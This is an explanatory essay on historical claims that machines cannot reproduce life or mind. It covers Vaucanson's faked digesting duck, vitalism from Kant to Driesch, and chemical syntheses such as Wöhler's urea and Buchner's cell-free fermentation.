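# Claims that life and mind cannot be reproduced by machines, and how they have fared

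## What it means to say that a machine cannot do something

An impossibility claim about machines is a statement that no machine, or no machine of a given kind, will ever have some property or do some task. Philosophers, physicians, mathematicians and computer scientists have made such claims since the seventeenth century, about growth and reproduction in living bodies and about speech, originality, judgement, mathematical insight and consciousness in minds. The claims conflict with mechanism, the view that living things and minds work by the same physical causes as everything else. Some of the people who made them were vitalists, who thought that life depends on a force or principle absent from non-living matter. Many others accepted mechanism in biology and made an exception only for some capacity of the mind.

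The two sides in disputes over these claims often mean different things by "do", so they misunderstand each other from the start. An eighteenth-century metal duck illustrates the problem.

### Vaucanson's duck

The French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical flute player in Paris in 1738 and soon added a duck and a figure that played pipe and drum. Linda Hall Library's *Jacques de Vaucanson* dates these additions to later that year; Longreads' *The early days of robots* (2012) dates them to 1739, when profits from the flute player had begun to fall. The duck flapped its wings, drank, swallowed grain from a spectator's hand and some minutes later dropped something that looked like excrement. Riskin's *The Defecating Duck, Or, The Ambiguous Origins of Artificial Life* (2003) treats the duck as the unlikely ancestor of modern machines that simulate animal and intelligent processes.

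Vaucanson presented the duck's digestion as real. The full title of the 1742 English translation of his account, *An account of the mechanism of an automaton*, describes a duck "macerating the food, and voiding excrements". Weird Historian's *The Greatest Robot of the 1700s was a Pooping Duck* reprints a passage in which he also claimed to have exactly imitated the working of every part needed for eating, drinking and digestion.

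Vaucanson faked his mechanical duck's digestion. In *Vaucanson's Automata as Devices of Enlightenment*, Landes names two men who discovered this. The German writer Christian Friedrich Nicolai reported in 1783 that bellows and tubes drew the grain into the neck, while a compartment near the tail held a substance prepared beforehand to look like digested food, which a mechanism expelled at the right moment. In the next century, the magician Jean-Eugène Robert-Houdin helped restore the duck, found the same arrangement, and identified the substance as breadcrumbs dyed green. He said he would gladly have used the device in a conjuring trick.

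The flute player fared much better under inspection. The Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote Vaucanson's eulogy for the Académie des Sciences, recalled that suspicious visitors took the figure for a disguised serinette, a small barrel organ used to teach tunes to canaries, and thought the moving fingers were a fraud. The Academy examined it and found that it drew sound from the flute by the same operations as a human player. Condorcet also defended the duck, writing that it was not Vaucanson's fault if the physicians had guessed wrongly how digestion works, or if nature used different means from those he could imitate. The excuse is too generous, since Nicolai found no digestive process at all inside the duck. But Condorcet had recognized that a machine might do an animal's job by means unlike the animal's.

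### Result, function and inner nature

Someone who says that a machine cannot digest, write or think may mean that it cannot produce a visible result, that it cannot perform a function, or that it lacks a certain inner nature.

Vaucanson's duck produced the visible result of digestion without performing its function, which is to break food down so that a body can use it. A living duck's droppings change with its diet, but Vaucanson's duck would have released the same green crumbs after a meal of sawdust. An examiner can therefore tell result from function without opening the case, by varying the conditions and checking whether the output changes as it should. Teachers do the same when they change the questions to find out whether a pupil has memorised the answers.

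A machine can digest food without copying an animal's organs. Landes credits the Belgian artist Wim Delvoye with doing what Vaucanson had only pretended to do. Delvoye's *Cloaca* moves food through a series of pipes and containers, digests it and excretes the remains. Landes dates this to 2006, though Delvoye exhibited a working version in Antwerp in 2000.

Inner nature is harder to settle. Landes quotes the Oxford scholar Joseph Spence, who watched the duck eat and described it as "eager" for food and rejoicing when it had finished. Spence may have been joking, but his words attribute feelings of hunger and satisfaction to the machine. *Cloaca* also digests food, and nobody supposes that it enjoys it. Varying the food would not show whether a machine feels hungry. Opening the case would not obviously show it either, because an examiner who had traced every working part could still ask whether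 the machine felt anything. Some philosophers reply that there is no further question to ask, because anything with all the right functions has experience by virtue of having them. On their view inner nature is nothing more than function, and much of the argument about conscious machines depends on whether they are right.

Words such as "understand", "create" and "intelligent" easily shift between these meanings. Condorcet tells of a dispute over the silk trade in which one party stressed the uncommon intelligence that a weaver of silk cloth must have, hoping to win legal privileges for the manufacturers. The government consulted Vaucanson, who responded with a machine on which a donkey produced flowered fabric. He regarded it as a joke, but it showed that the function of weaving patterned cloth can be performed without an intelligent weaver at the loom. It did not show whether the weavers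 of Lyon used intelligence when they made the same cloth by hand.

### How strong the claim is

Impossibility claims also differ in how much they rule out. Suppose someone claims that "no machine can run a restaurant kitchen", and everyone agrees on what running a kitchen involves.

| Strength | The sentence in full | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible for any machine | No machine will ever run a restaurant kitchen. | One machine, of any design and in any year, that runs one. |
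| Impossible by a given method | No machine that follows hand-written rules will ever run a restaurant kitchen. | One rule-following machine that runs one. A machine that learned the work from examples leaves the claim untouched. |
| Impossible by a given date | No machine will run a restaurant kitchen before 2040. | One machine that runs one by the end of 2039. A success in 2041 comes too late to count. |

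Observation can confirm a claim that no machine will do something by a given date. If every kitchen still has a human in charge on 1 January 2040, for example, then the claim that no machine would run a kitchen by that date was correct. Observation cannot confirm a claim about every possible machine, because the next design might work. Each failed machine supports such a claim a little, but the claim needs better grounds than a list of failures.

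Claims about a method raise a different problem, which is deciding what counts as part of the method. Suppose the rule-following kitchen machine also contains a component that learned from photographs to recognise burnt onions. Its builders will say that the rules run the kitchen and the component only helps, while a critic will say that the component does the part that rules could never do. Both have a reasonable argument, so they should agree on what counts before the machine is tested.

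People who say that a machine cannot do something switch between stronger and weaker versions of the claim without saying so. A critic shows that one method fails and concludes that no machine could succeed. Or a machine succeeds, and someone who had ruled out all machines says he meant only the older kind. Judging a claim fairly therefore requires checking its original wording.

### What the claim rests on

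A mathematical proof is the strongest basis for saying that a machine cannot do something. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that no machine, however intelligent, will compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules and, given enough time, can perform any computation that an ordinary computer can.

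We can prove that some functions cannot be computed by any program. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so we can arrange all possible programs in a numbered list. Define a function *f* on the whole numbers. If program number *n*, given the number *n* as its input, eventually stops and gives a number, let *f*(*n*) be that number plus one. Otherwise, let *f*(*n*) be zero. Then *f* differs from program 1 on the input 1, from program 2 on the input 2, and so on down the list. Since the list contains every program, no program computes *f*.

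The proof is beyond dispute, but it concerns Turing machines. Extending it to every physical device requires the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical system can. Nobody can prove this thesis as a theorem. Fox supports it by arguing from physics that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may need exponentially more time. A proof may also not apply to the property that people care about. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 from computability theory that humans cannot, in general, guarantee control over intelligent machines. Fox disputes part of this, finding that Rice's theorem, a standard result about what no general procedure can decide about programs, does not automatically apply to traits such as being moral or safely contained.

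The other thing that Fox says no machine can do is break the laws of physics. "No machine will send a signal faster than light" is a claim of this sort. It is as secure as the known law it rests on, which is very secure but not perfectly so. Fox recalls that an anomaly in Mercury's orbit led physicists to revise Newton's theory. Physical laws also apply to brains, so a limit on all physical systems cannot by itself show that a human being does something that no machine could do, unless human beings are somehow exempt from it.

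Far more claims have rested on the absence of any known mechanism. The argument is that no arrangement of parts does something because nobody can explain how one would. In the 1730s it was fair to say that nobody could explain digestion, since physicians still disagreed about it, and many vitalists reasoned in the same way about life as a whole. The strength of the argument depends on how hard people have looked for a mechanism and whether they would have recognised one, and a single discovery can suddenly remove its basis.

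Other claims rest on intuition, the sense that a machine is not the sort of thing that could do this. Landes quotes the philosopher Denis Diderot telling his readers to keep in mind "that a man is not a machine". Diderot offered this as a maxim, without an argument. Such intuitions are easy to mock, but they are sometimes correct. They may also be hard to avoid when the subject is experience, since nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly and everyone has to start from some assumption.

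### Programs, rules and learning

Since the mid-twentieth century, most impossibility claims have concerned digital computers. A computer program is a set of exact instructions that a computer carries out step by step. In principle, a person could follow the same instructions without a computer. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* describes how Turing wrote a chess program before he had a machine to test it on, using stacks of paper that gave the next move in reply to each of the opponent's moves.

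Symbolic AI, the main approach to artificial intelligence from the 1950s to the 1980s, consists of programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, which may stand for words, chess pieces or statements in logic. The organisers of a 1956 summer conference at Dartmouth College conjectured in their proposal, which launched the name "artificial intelligence", that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. IBM's Deep Blue, a later program related to symbolic AI, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined up to 200 million possible moves a second and chose among them with a rating system that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had devised. The drawback of symbolic AI, as Distillations notes of the early programs, was that people had to enter all the knowledge of the world that the programs used, which proved exceptionally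 difficult for human language.

In a system that learns from data, programmers write the learning procedure, and the system acquires its knowledge from examples. The most common kind is the neural network, a large set of simple, connected calculations whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the computer feeds in an example, measures the error in the output, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this a huge number of times. The finished network still runs as a program, one arithmetic step at a time, but no programmer wrote the rules it follows, and specialists often struggle to work them out from the numbers.

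A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes a reply by predicting a short piece of text, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. An argument that nobody could write down all the rules of ordinary conversation therefore applies directly to symbolic AI, but needs an extra step to apply to a language model.

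Even an expert can misjudge from the outside what a program is doing. In the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov, Deep Blue gave up a piece for no good reason. Kasparov could explain the move only as secret human help or humanlike ingenuity. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, revealed long afterwards that the program had failed to find a best move and played one at random.

### Four verdicts

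A machine refutes an impossibility claim when it does what the claim ruled out, in the sense and to the degree that the person making the claim meant. Fox mentions two simple cases, the claims that no machine would ever invent logical proofs and that none would beat a professional of the ninth and highest rank at the board game Go. Machines have since done both.

A claim that machines cannot do something is "still standing" if no machine has done it yet. The term describes only the present and leaves open whether the claim is true.

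After a machine has done what a claim said it could not, the person who held the claim, or a later defender, has sometimes explained that the words always meant something more. People often stop counting a task as intelligent once a machine can do it, a habit called the AI effect. But the objection behind such a revision can be sound. A visitor who heard about the breadcrumbs and said that the duck had never really digested anything was correct, and was not changing the meaning of the word, because everybody had understood digestion to mean more than producing droppings. A revision is fair only if the stricter meaning was already in the holder's earlier words or in the ordinary use of the term before the machine succeeded.

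Some people grant that a machine might act exactly as a person does but deny that it would have something else, usually experience or understanding. Behaviour cannot test this claim, so better performance by a machine would not count against it. The claim may well be true, and arguments or evidence about how the machine works inside may bear on it.

The same sentence can receive several of these verdicts, depending on what the speaker means. Suppose a spectator at Vaucanson's show declares that no machine can digest. If he means that no machine can produce the visible result, the duck proves him wrong within minutes. If he means that no machine can perform the function, he is not proved wrong until *Cloaca*, some 260 years later. If he responds to *Cloaca* by adding that true digestion requires a creature that feels hunger, he has changed his claim to one that no machine's behaviour can test.

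People who agree on how each past claim has fared still disagree about what the record implies for new claims. Some hold that the long run of refuted claims is a reason to distrust the next one, and others hold that each one must be judged on its own grounds.

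## The case that living things need more than mechanism

Vitalists had a reasonable case for much of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, because the machines people knew could not do what living things do. Vaucanson's mechanical duck did not hatch from an egg, heal a torn wing or lay eggs. The German naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach cut pieces off hydras, small freshwater animals with a tube-shaped body and a ring of tentacles, and found that they regrew the missing parts, which no clock could do. Mechanism then usually meant explaining a body by the size, shape and motion of its parts, and nobody could explain in those terms how a hydra regrows its head.

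### Kinds of vitalism

Vitalists agreed that living things differ from everything else but disagreed about why. Some believed in a special substance or force. Wolfe, in *Vitalism in early modern medical and philosophical thought*, describes the "vital spirits" of Renaissance medicine, a very fine matter that carried heat and activity through the body. The Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont (1579–1644) believed in an *archeus*, an agent inside the body that knew how to build and govern it, and whose passions could make the body ill. In the nineteenth century, some chemists held that only a vital force could make the compounds found in organisms, even after Friedrich Wöhler synthesized urea in 1828. Louis Pasteur treated fermentation as an act of living cells.

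Scientists can test for a force of this kind. *The Uniqueness of Life*, a Gifford lecture from about 1919, reports two late proposals. Marcus Hartog, a biologist at Cork who had studied dividing cells for years, thought that known physical forces could not account for all the movements inside them, and he called the extra force "mitokinetism". Richard Assheton suggested that cells attract one another through an energy peculiar to living matter, which mathematicians could measure and use in calculations, as they do with gravity. He argued that this attraction would make the hollow ball of cells in an early embryo fold inwards, as it does in nature. The lecture also mentions Curt Herbst's discovery that the cells of a sea urchin embryo separate in seawater without calcium. Biologists have since found that the forces Hartog and Assheton were looking for are chemical and mechanical. Proteins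 on the surfaces of cells, many of which need calcium to work, hold the cells together, while protein fibres and molecular motors move the contents of a dividing cell.

Other vitalists thought that ordinary forces produce all the movement in an organism, but that an organising principle directs them. Georg Ernst Stahl (1659–1734), a German professor of medicine, thought this principle was the soul. This kind of vitalism is harder to test, because a principle that only directs adds no force for an instrument to detect.

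The most modest view is that biology needs concepts of its own, such as function and development, whatever living things are made of. The Montpellier physicians who first called their doctrine vitalism, in the second half of the eighteenth century, came close to this view. According to Wolfe, they were trying to describe features of the whole organised body, and the portrayal of vitalism as belief in a supernatural life force came chiefly from their opponents. Blumenbach took a similar position. He inferred from his hydras that living matter has a *Bildungstrieb*, or formative drive, but warned that this name, like the names of other vital powers, "of itself, explains nothing". He used it as Newton had used "gravity", to label a regular effect whose cause he did not know. *The Uniqueness of Life* answers the question "Mechanism or Vitalism?" with "Neither". It argues that the physics and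 chemistry of its day could not answer the distinctive questions of biology, but does not conclude that they never would. This position rules out very little, and a discovery can narrow it without refuting it.

### Kant's blade of grass

The philosopher Immanuel Kant made the best-known claim that mechanism cannot explain living things. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he called it absurd to hope that another Newton would one day explain even a blade of grass by natural laws that no intention had arranged.

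Kant gave his reason by comparing organisms with a watch. One wheel in a watch moves another but did not make it, and a watch neither repairs itself nor produces more watches. A tree's leaves feed the trunk that produces them. The parts of an organism build and maintain one another, and each exists for the others because they need what it does. A mechanical explanation, as Kant understood it, starts from parts that already exist and shows how they combine into a whole. If the parts make one another, the explanation has no such parts to start from. He concluded that people can make sense of an organism only by thinking of it as if a plan of the whole had guided the making of its parts.

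Kant's claim was about human understanding, not about a vital force in grass. He told naturalists to push mechanical explanation as far as it would go, and he thought it presumptuous to rule out a hidden mechanism in nature sufficient to produce organisms.

Biologists have since answered Kant's argument. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection, published in 1859, explains how parts come to serve one another without anyone's intention, because plants whose parts happened to work together better left more offspring. Cell biology supplies the starting point that Kant could not find, since a grass plant grows from a cell whose working parts came from the parent plants. Scientists have not fully explained how that chain began, at the origin of life, and they have no complete account of a blade of grass. But botanists can explain much of its growth by genes, hormones and water pressure, and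 they have found no step that needs an intention. Kant's claim therefore fails as he worded it. His observation about how people think of organisms has lasted better, since biologists still identify a root or a leaf partly by what it does for the plant.

### Kelvin and the heat engine

A century after Kant, the physicist William Thomson, Lord Kelvin, wrote in the *Fortnightly Review* of March 1892 that the influence of life on matter is "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". He attributed energy's tendency to go to waste as heat to the chance motions of huge numbers of atoms, but living things seemed to him to behave differently. His examples were human will, which directs the motion of particles, and the growth of generation after generation of plants from a single seed. He called these effects infinitely different from "any possible result" of atoms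 meeting by chance. This claim is broader than the first, which the word "hitherto" limits to the science of 1892.

Most readers now meet these words in a composite quotation, which also appears in arguments about AI. *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, an essay attacking vitalism, places them between a statement that the animal body does not act as a heat engine and another that biologists are returning to a "vital principle". Kelvin made the first statement forty years before these words, in *On the Mechanical action of Radiant Heat or Light*, a paper for the Royal Society of Edinburgh's 1851–52 session. The second dates from 1903.

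Kelvin was right that the body is not a heat engine. A heat engine, such as a steam engine, takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and gives the rest to something cold. Thomson, in *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat*, proved that no such engine can be more efficient than a reversible one, meaning an engine that can run backwards and undo everything it did. Suppose that engine A gets more work from the same heat than a reversible engine B working between the same two temperatures. Use some of A's work to drive B backwards, so that B returns to the hot source all the heat that A took. The source is then as it was, yet some work is left over, and its energy can have come only from the cold side. Kelvin's axiom forbids this. It states that no "inanimate material agency" can get work by cooling something below the temperature of the coldest object around it, which is one form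 of the second law of thermodynamics. The best possible efficiency therefore depends only on the two temperatures. Measured in kelvins, which count from absolute zero, it is

efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature).

A working muscle can turn about 25% of the chemical energy it uses into work, and the body around it is at about 310 K, or 37 °C. If muscle were a heat engine with the body as its cold side, its hot side would have to be at

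310 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 413 K,

or about 140 °C. Even a perfect engine would need that temperature, and meat cooks well below it. Giving the waste heat to freezing air at 273 K would not help enough, since the hot side would still have to reach 364 K, or 91 °C. A hot spot only three degrees warmer than the rest of the body would allow an efficiency of about 1%.

The sum applies to animals only if the second law does. Nobody has found an animal that breaks that law, but Kelvin's axiom covered only inanimate things. In *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy* (1852), he judged that living things probably never break the law. In 1892 he still called it "conceivable" that animals might run on the heat of their surroundings. Quotewise, a collection of quotations, prints his sentence about this just before the famous one. Max Planck's 1897 statement of the law made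 no exception for life, as hyportnex points out in *When was Kelvin's vitalism rejected in physics?*, on a history of science forum.

Muscles avoid the limit on heat engines because they do not turn their fuel's energy into heat first. A protein called myosin splits a fuel molecule, changes shape and pulls on a neighbouring filament, all at body temperature. Kelvin understood the principle in 1852 and guessed that the chemical forces in the body did their work through electricity. Electric motors are not heat engines either, but they are machines. *The Uniqueness of Life* still objected in 1919 that nobody had explained muscle contraction by physics and chemistry. Researchers found the outline of the answer in 1954, when they showed that a muscle shortens as two sets of filaments slide past each other.

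Kelvin went beyond mechanism for a different reason. In the 1852 paper he held that animals get their energy from food and have no inherent power to produce work. But he argued that we each know from consciousness that the will directs this energy, and he inferred that animals can apply forces directly to particles inside their bodies. A person who feels the decision to raise an arm, however, cannot learn from that feeling how the decision moves the particles, or whether the decision is itself a physical process.

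By 1903 Kelvin was more emphatic. At a lecture in London he said that science compels belief in a directive power, and asked his audience to imagine atoms falling together of their own accord to make a crystal, a sprig of moss, a microbe or a living animal. The next day he wrote to *The Times* to withdraw the crystal, which he thought chance meetings of atoms might well describe, but he kept the moss. The botanist William Thiselton-Dyer complained that Kelvin had wiped out Darwin's work with a stroke of the pen. The complaint was fair, because Kelvin had offered a choice between creative power and chance, and natural selection is neither. It keeps the variants that work and builds on them over many generations, so a moss does not have to form by atoms falling together.

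### Driesch's divided embryos

The German embryologist Hans Driesch based his vitalism on an experiment. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux had reported that when he killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle, the other grew into half an embryo. This suggested that the egg contains a layout of the future body, which cell division cuts up so that each cell receives the parts for its own region. Driesch tried something similar on sea urchins in 1891:

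1. He took embryos that had just divided into two cells.
2. He shook them in seawater until some of the pairs came apart.
3. He let the single cells develop. At first each divided as half of a normal embryo would, which seemed to support Roux.
4. By the next day the half-embryos had closed up into small hollow balls. The survivors grew into complete larvae, smaller than usual.

Roux had left the dead cell attached to the living one, and the dead cell still affected how the living one developed. When J. F. McClendon completely removed one of the two cells of a frog embryo in 1910, the remaining cell developed into a whole embryo. Driesch also squeezed sea urchin embryos between glass plates, which pushed cell nuclei into regions they would not normally occupy. The embryos still developed into normal larvae after he released them.

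Driesch eventually concluded that no machine could explain such results. His argument ran roughly as follows:

- If physical causes alone control development, the embryo must contain a very complex machine, with different parts in different places, that builds the body.
- Each separated cell built a whole body, so each must have contained the whole machine.
- Nobody can divide such a machine in two and get two whole machines.
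- Therefore physical causes alone do not control development.

He called the missing cause *entelechy*, a term he took from Aristotle. He held that entelechy occupies no space, so dividing the embryo does not divide it. *The Uniqueness of Life* explains that, in his view, entelechy does not arise from complicated arrangements of matter and intervenes only at certain steps, directing physical and chemical processes to a different result.

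A complex machine can divide into two whole machines if it can read and copy stored instructions, so the argument's premise that this is impossible is false. Before a cell divides, it copies its full set of hereditary instructions, and each new cell also receives some of the equipment for reading them. Driesch had assumed that a machine for building a body must have the same spatial layout as the body, so half the machine could build only half the body.

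Cells with the same instructions can become gut or skin because they exchange chemical signals and respond to substances that the egg distributes unevenly. A cell that loses its neighbour also loses that neighbour's signals, so it can develop differently. The first two divisions of a sea urchin egg run from top to bottom, so each resulting cell gets material from both ends. In the 1930s, the Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius separated the top half of an older embryo from the bottom half, and the top half became a hollow ball with no gut. When he added a few small cells from the very bottom, their signals caused the top half to grow into a nearly complete larva. If entelechy could make a whole larva from one cell of a pair, it is hard to see why it could not do the same for the top half.

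Driesch could not have known most of this, but he drew a stronger conclusion than his evidence allowed. He had ruled out only the machines he could imagine, and he treated that as proof that something non-mechanical was involved. *The Uniqueness of Life* warns against this step, noting that evidence against one theory supports another only if one of the two must be true.

Critics also objected that entelechy would violate the conservation of energy. Experimenters had measured the energy that a man took in and gave out in a closed chamber over several days, and the two amounts seemed to match. According to the lecture, this evidence was less than decisive because the measurements were not perfectly exact, and because the physicist J. H. Poynting had argued, in discussing the will, that a force which only deflects a moving particle does no work. Kelvin's directing principle needed no energy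 for the same reason. But the second law of thermodynamics still raises a difficulty. Anything that could steer molecules without using energy could send the fast ones one way and the slow ones the other, and so run an engine on the heat of its surroundings, which the law forbids.

### The objection that a vital force is only a name

In Molière's comedy *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), a would-be doctor says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which renames the effect without explaining it. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley made the same objection to vitalism. Hydrogen and oxygen combine to form water, which behaves unlike either gas, yet nobody explains the change by saying that "aquosity" has entered it. Huxley saw no better reason to say that "vitality" enters living matter. His grandson Julian Huxley compared explaining life by a vital force to explaining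 a railway engine by its *élan locomotif*, or locomotive force.

*On the Mutual Relations of the Vital and Physical Forces*, a nineteenth-century paper in the *Philosophical Transactions*, quotes a related complaint by a Dr Bostock about the *anima*, the governing soul of Stahl's medicine. The *anima* supposedly prevented and repaired injuries with every sign of reason, yet was itself unintelligent. *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* adds that someone who believes a vital force moves the hand still cannot predict whether the moving hand will give off heat or absorb it.

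The objection is sound against anyone who offers the name as an explanation, but not against Blumenbach, who made the same point himself, or Assheton, who wanted his force measured. Newton's gravity was also a name for an unknown cause, but astronomers could use its formula to calculate the paths of planets. Driesch argued that entelechy must exist, yet he gave no law for when it acts or what it does, so nobody could use it to predict how an embryo would develop. Even where the objection succeeds, mechanists still have to explain how a hydra regrows its head.

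Ernst Mayr (1904–2005), an evolutionary biologist, thought it unhistorical to ridicule the vitalists. He agreed with Driesch that many basic problems of biology cannot be solved by a philosophy like Descartes's, which treats the organism as simply a machine, and wrote that "the logic of the critique of the vitalists was impeccable". He was right about their criticism of the mechanism of their day, since a clockwork of fixed parts with no stored instructions could not have done what Driesch's embryos did. But Driesch's own argument was flawed, because he meant it to exclude every possible machine.

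Almost all biologists had abandoned vitalism by 1931, more than twenty years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. They still could not explain how an egg develops into an animal, but the search for physical causes had led to experiments, which the idea of entelechy had not.

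## What chemists and biologists have made from non-living matter

Some of the vitalists' claims were specific enough for a chemist to test. One was that only a vital force can make the substances found in living bodies, which implies that nobody could make them in a laboratory. Some vitalists made similar claims about life's processes, such as fermentation. Since 1828 chemists and biologists have done much of what these claims ruled out. But they have often started from materials that came from living organisms, and what each success proves depends partly on its starting materials.

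### Wöhler's urea

Mammals get rid of surplus nitrogen in urea, a compound that chemists before 1828 knew only as an animal product. The German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made it without meaning to. In 1824 he treated cyanogen, a poisonous gas, with ammonia dissolved in water. He obtained oxalic acid, which occurs in rhubarb, and some white crystals that he could not identify. The same crystals appeared whenever he tried to make a salt called ammonium cyanate, for instance by mixing silver cyanate with ammonium chloride:

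AgOCN + NH₄Cl → AgCl + NH₄OCN

NH₄OCN → CO(NH₂)₂

In the first reaction, silver cyanate and ammonium chloride exchange ions, forming ammonium cyanate and silver chloride, which settles out as a solid. In the second, the ammonium cyanate turns into urea. Both compounds contain one carbon atom, one oxygen, two nitrogens and four hydrogens, in different arrangements.

On 22 February 1828 Wöhler wrote to his former teacher, the Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius, that he could make urea "without need of a kidney or even an animal". *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry* (Ramberg 2000) traces what chemists thought of this result then and later. Wöhler had wanted to test whether the same elements in the same proportions could form two different substances, which chemists now call isomers. He had expected a salt but got urea, which is not one. Berzelius was delighted and thought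 it very odd that the salt's properties had vanished, but he did not mention the vital force.

Berzelius still believed in a vital force in 1837, nine years after Wöhler made urea. In that year's edition of his textbook, he introduced organic chemistry with 26 pages on how the organic and inorganic worlds differ. He described the vital force as lying outside the elements and, unlike gravity, not being one of their original properties. He did not mention Wöhler or urea.

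The physiologist Johannes Müller accepted that Wöhler had made urea from inorganic materials, but doubted that urea was truly organic. His doubt resembles the AI effect, because chemists had classed urea as an animal substance until Wöhler made it. Müller did have some grounds for doubt, since urea is a waste product and not part of the body's tissues, and chemists had no agreed definition of an organic substance. They had paid little attention to Wöhler's synthesis of oxalic acid in 1824, perhaps because they did not consider it organic.

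### Why urea did not refute vitalism

According to a story that many textbooks repeat, Wöhler's synthesis killed vitalism at a stroke. The argument behind the story runs as follows:

- Only a vital force can produce organic compounds.
- Wöhler produced an organic compound from inorganic ones.
- Therefore there is no vital force.

Wöhler's synthesis of urea showed that at least one organic compound can form without a vital force, but it did not rule out such a force. Berzelius could accept the result and still think that the force made other compounds or arranged them into organs. As Ramberg explains, chemists of the time distinguished organic substances from organised bodies, meaning whole plants and animals, and nobody had made an organised body. Vitalists also believed too many different things for one experiment to refute them all.

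Wöhler himself asked Berzelius whether he had really made an organic substance from inorganic ones, since making cyanic acid and ammonia always required something that had once been organic. A *Naturphilosoph*, he wrote, would say that the organic had not yet disappeared from the animal charcoal or from the compounds made with it. Wöhler disliked *Naturphilosophie*, a Romantic philosophy of nature, so he was probably sneering. In 1944, however, the historian Douglas McKie argued in earnest that Wöhler's starting materials were organic. Defenders of Wöhler could reply that Carl Wilhelm Scheele had prepared the same ingredients from minerals long before. The *Naturphilosoph*'s objection also assumes that charcoal keeps something of the animal's life, and chemists have never found that carbon from bones forms different compounds from carbon from rock.

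The story that Wöhler's synthesis of urea suddenly ended vitalism appeared in print only years afterward. Ramberg found the earliest published version in Hermann Kopp's history of chemistry, in volumes from 1843 and 1847. Kopp wrote that Wöhler had destroyed the accepted distinction between organic and inorganic compounds, but he did not claim that the synthesis had refuted the vital force. Hermann Kolbe, a former student of Wöhler's, gave a fuller version in his 1854 textbook, and that version became the model for later ones. The most extravagant account is in Bernard Jaffe's popular history *Crucibles* (1931), in which Wöhler tries repeatedly to discredit the vital force until a miracle happens one afternoon.

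Ramberg examined 33 American textbooks published between 1922 and 1996. Thirty of them mention Wöhler's urea, and 21 mention a vital force or a gulf between organic and inorganic chemistry. McGill University's *A Vital Force* still says that a single experiment destroyed vitalism in 1828. Ramberg suspects that Kopp heard the story from Wöhler or from Wöhler's friend Justus Liebig, rather than making it up. He notes that Wöhler called his urea "artificial" several times in the 1828 paper, as if he had vitalism in mind. These chemists probably recognized the importance of the synthesis only as they made more organic compounds and came to see themselves as founders of a new science.

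### Vinegar from coal

Urea might have been an exception, so later syntheses did more damage to the claim that nobody could make organic compounds. In 1845 Kolbe reported a route to acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, that started from carbon disulfide, a compound of carbon and sulphur:

1. He treated hot carbon disulfide vapour with chlorine, which gave carbon tetrachloride.
2. He passed the carbon tetrachloride through a red-hot tube. This produced a compound with two carbon atoms joined together.
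3. He exposed that compound to chlorine, water and sunlight, and obtained trichloroacetic acid.
4. He replaced its three chlorine atoms with hydrogen, which left acetic acid.

Wöhler's last step had only rearranged a molecule, while Kolbe built a larger one from simple parts. McKie dated the start of organic synthesis from this work and described it as making acetic acid from coal. But coal comes from ancient plants, so a determined *Naturphilosoph* could have repeated his objection. The French chemist Marcelin Berthelot later made many more organic compounds, often more directly from the elements than Wöhler had. In 1871 the chemist Johannes Wislicenus wrote that the boundary between organic and inorganic had faded as the number of such compounds grew.

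Kolbe recalled in his textbook that people had been sure nobody could make the compounds, because they thought a chemist would first have to make the organs that produce them. He had shown that this was unnecessary, but he added that people still considered it impossible to make the organs.

### Fermentation without living yeast

Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide:

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

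Liebig thought that decaying matter set off fermentation. From the late 1850s Louis Pasteur argued that living yeast cells carried it out and that it did not happen without them. He had good evidence. He put a trace of yeast into a solution of sugar, an ammonium salt and minerals, with no decaying protein in it, and the yeast multiplied as the sugar fermented. Several chemists, including Pasteur, also tried to extract an active substance from yeast and failed.

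In 1897, two years after Pasteur's death, the German chemist Eduard Buchner succeeded in fermenting sugar without living yeast cells. He ground brewer's yeast with sand and a powdery earth until the cells broke, wrapped the paste in cloth and squeezed out the juice with a hydraulic press. When he added sugar to preserve the juice, it began to bubble, giving off carbon dioxide and producing alcohol. Critics suggested that scraps of living matter had survived in the juice. Buchner replied that it still worked after being filtered, after being dried and redissolved, and in the presence of antiseptics that stop living yeast from growing.

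Pasteur was right that living yeast ferments the sugar in a brewer's vat, and Liebig was wrong that decaying matter causes it. But Pasteur was wrong that fermentation requires living cells. Buchner's juice contained enzymes, proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions and keep working after the cell dies.

The enzymes still came from yeast, but in 1969 two American teams reported that they had made an enzyme by joining amino acids together chemically. The enzyme was ribonuclease, which cuts up the molecule RNA. This also refuted a claim that a vitalist could still have made, that only a living thing can make an enzyme.

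### Sea urchin eggs and sealed broth

In 1899 Jacques Loeb, a German-born physiologist working at Woods Hole in Massachusetts, got sea urchin eggs to develop without sperm. He put unfertilised eggs into seawater with extra magnesium chloride for about two hours, then returned them to ordinary seawater. Some of them divided and grew into swimming larvae. In most animals an egg does not develop until a sperm enters it, so it had been easy to suppose that the sperm passed on something vital. Driesch had also worked with sea urchin embryos, but unlike Loeb he had concluded that physics and chemistry could not explain how they developed.

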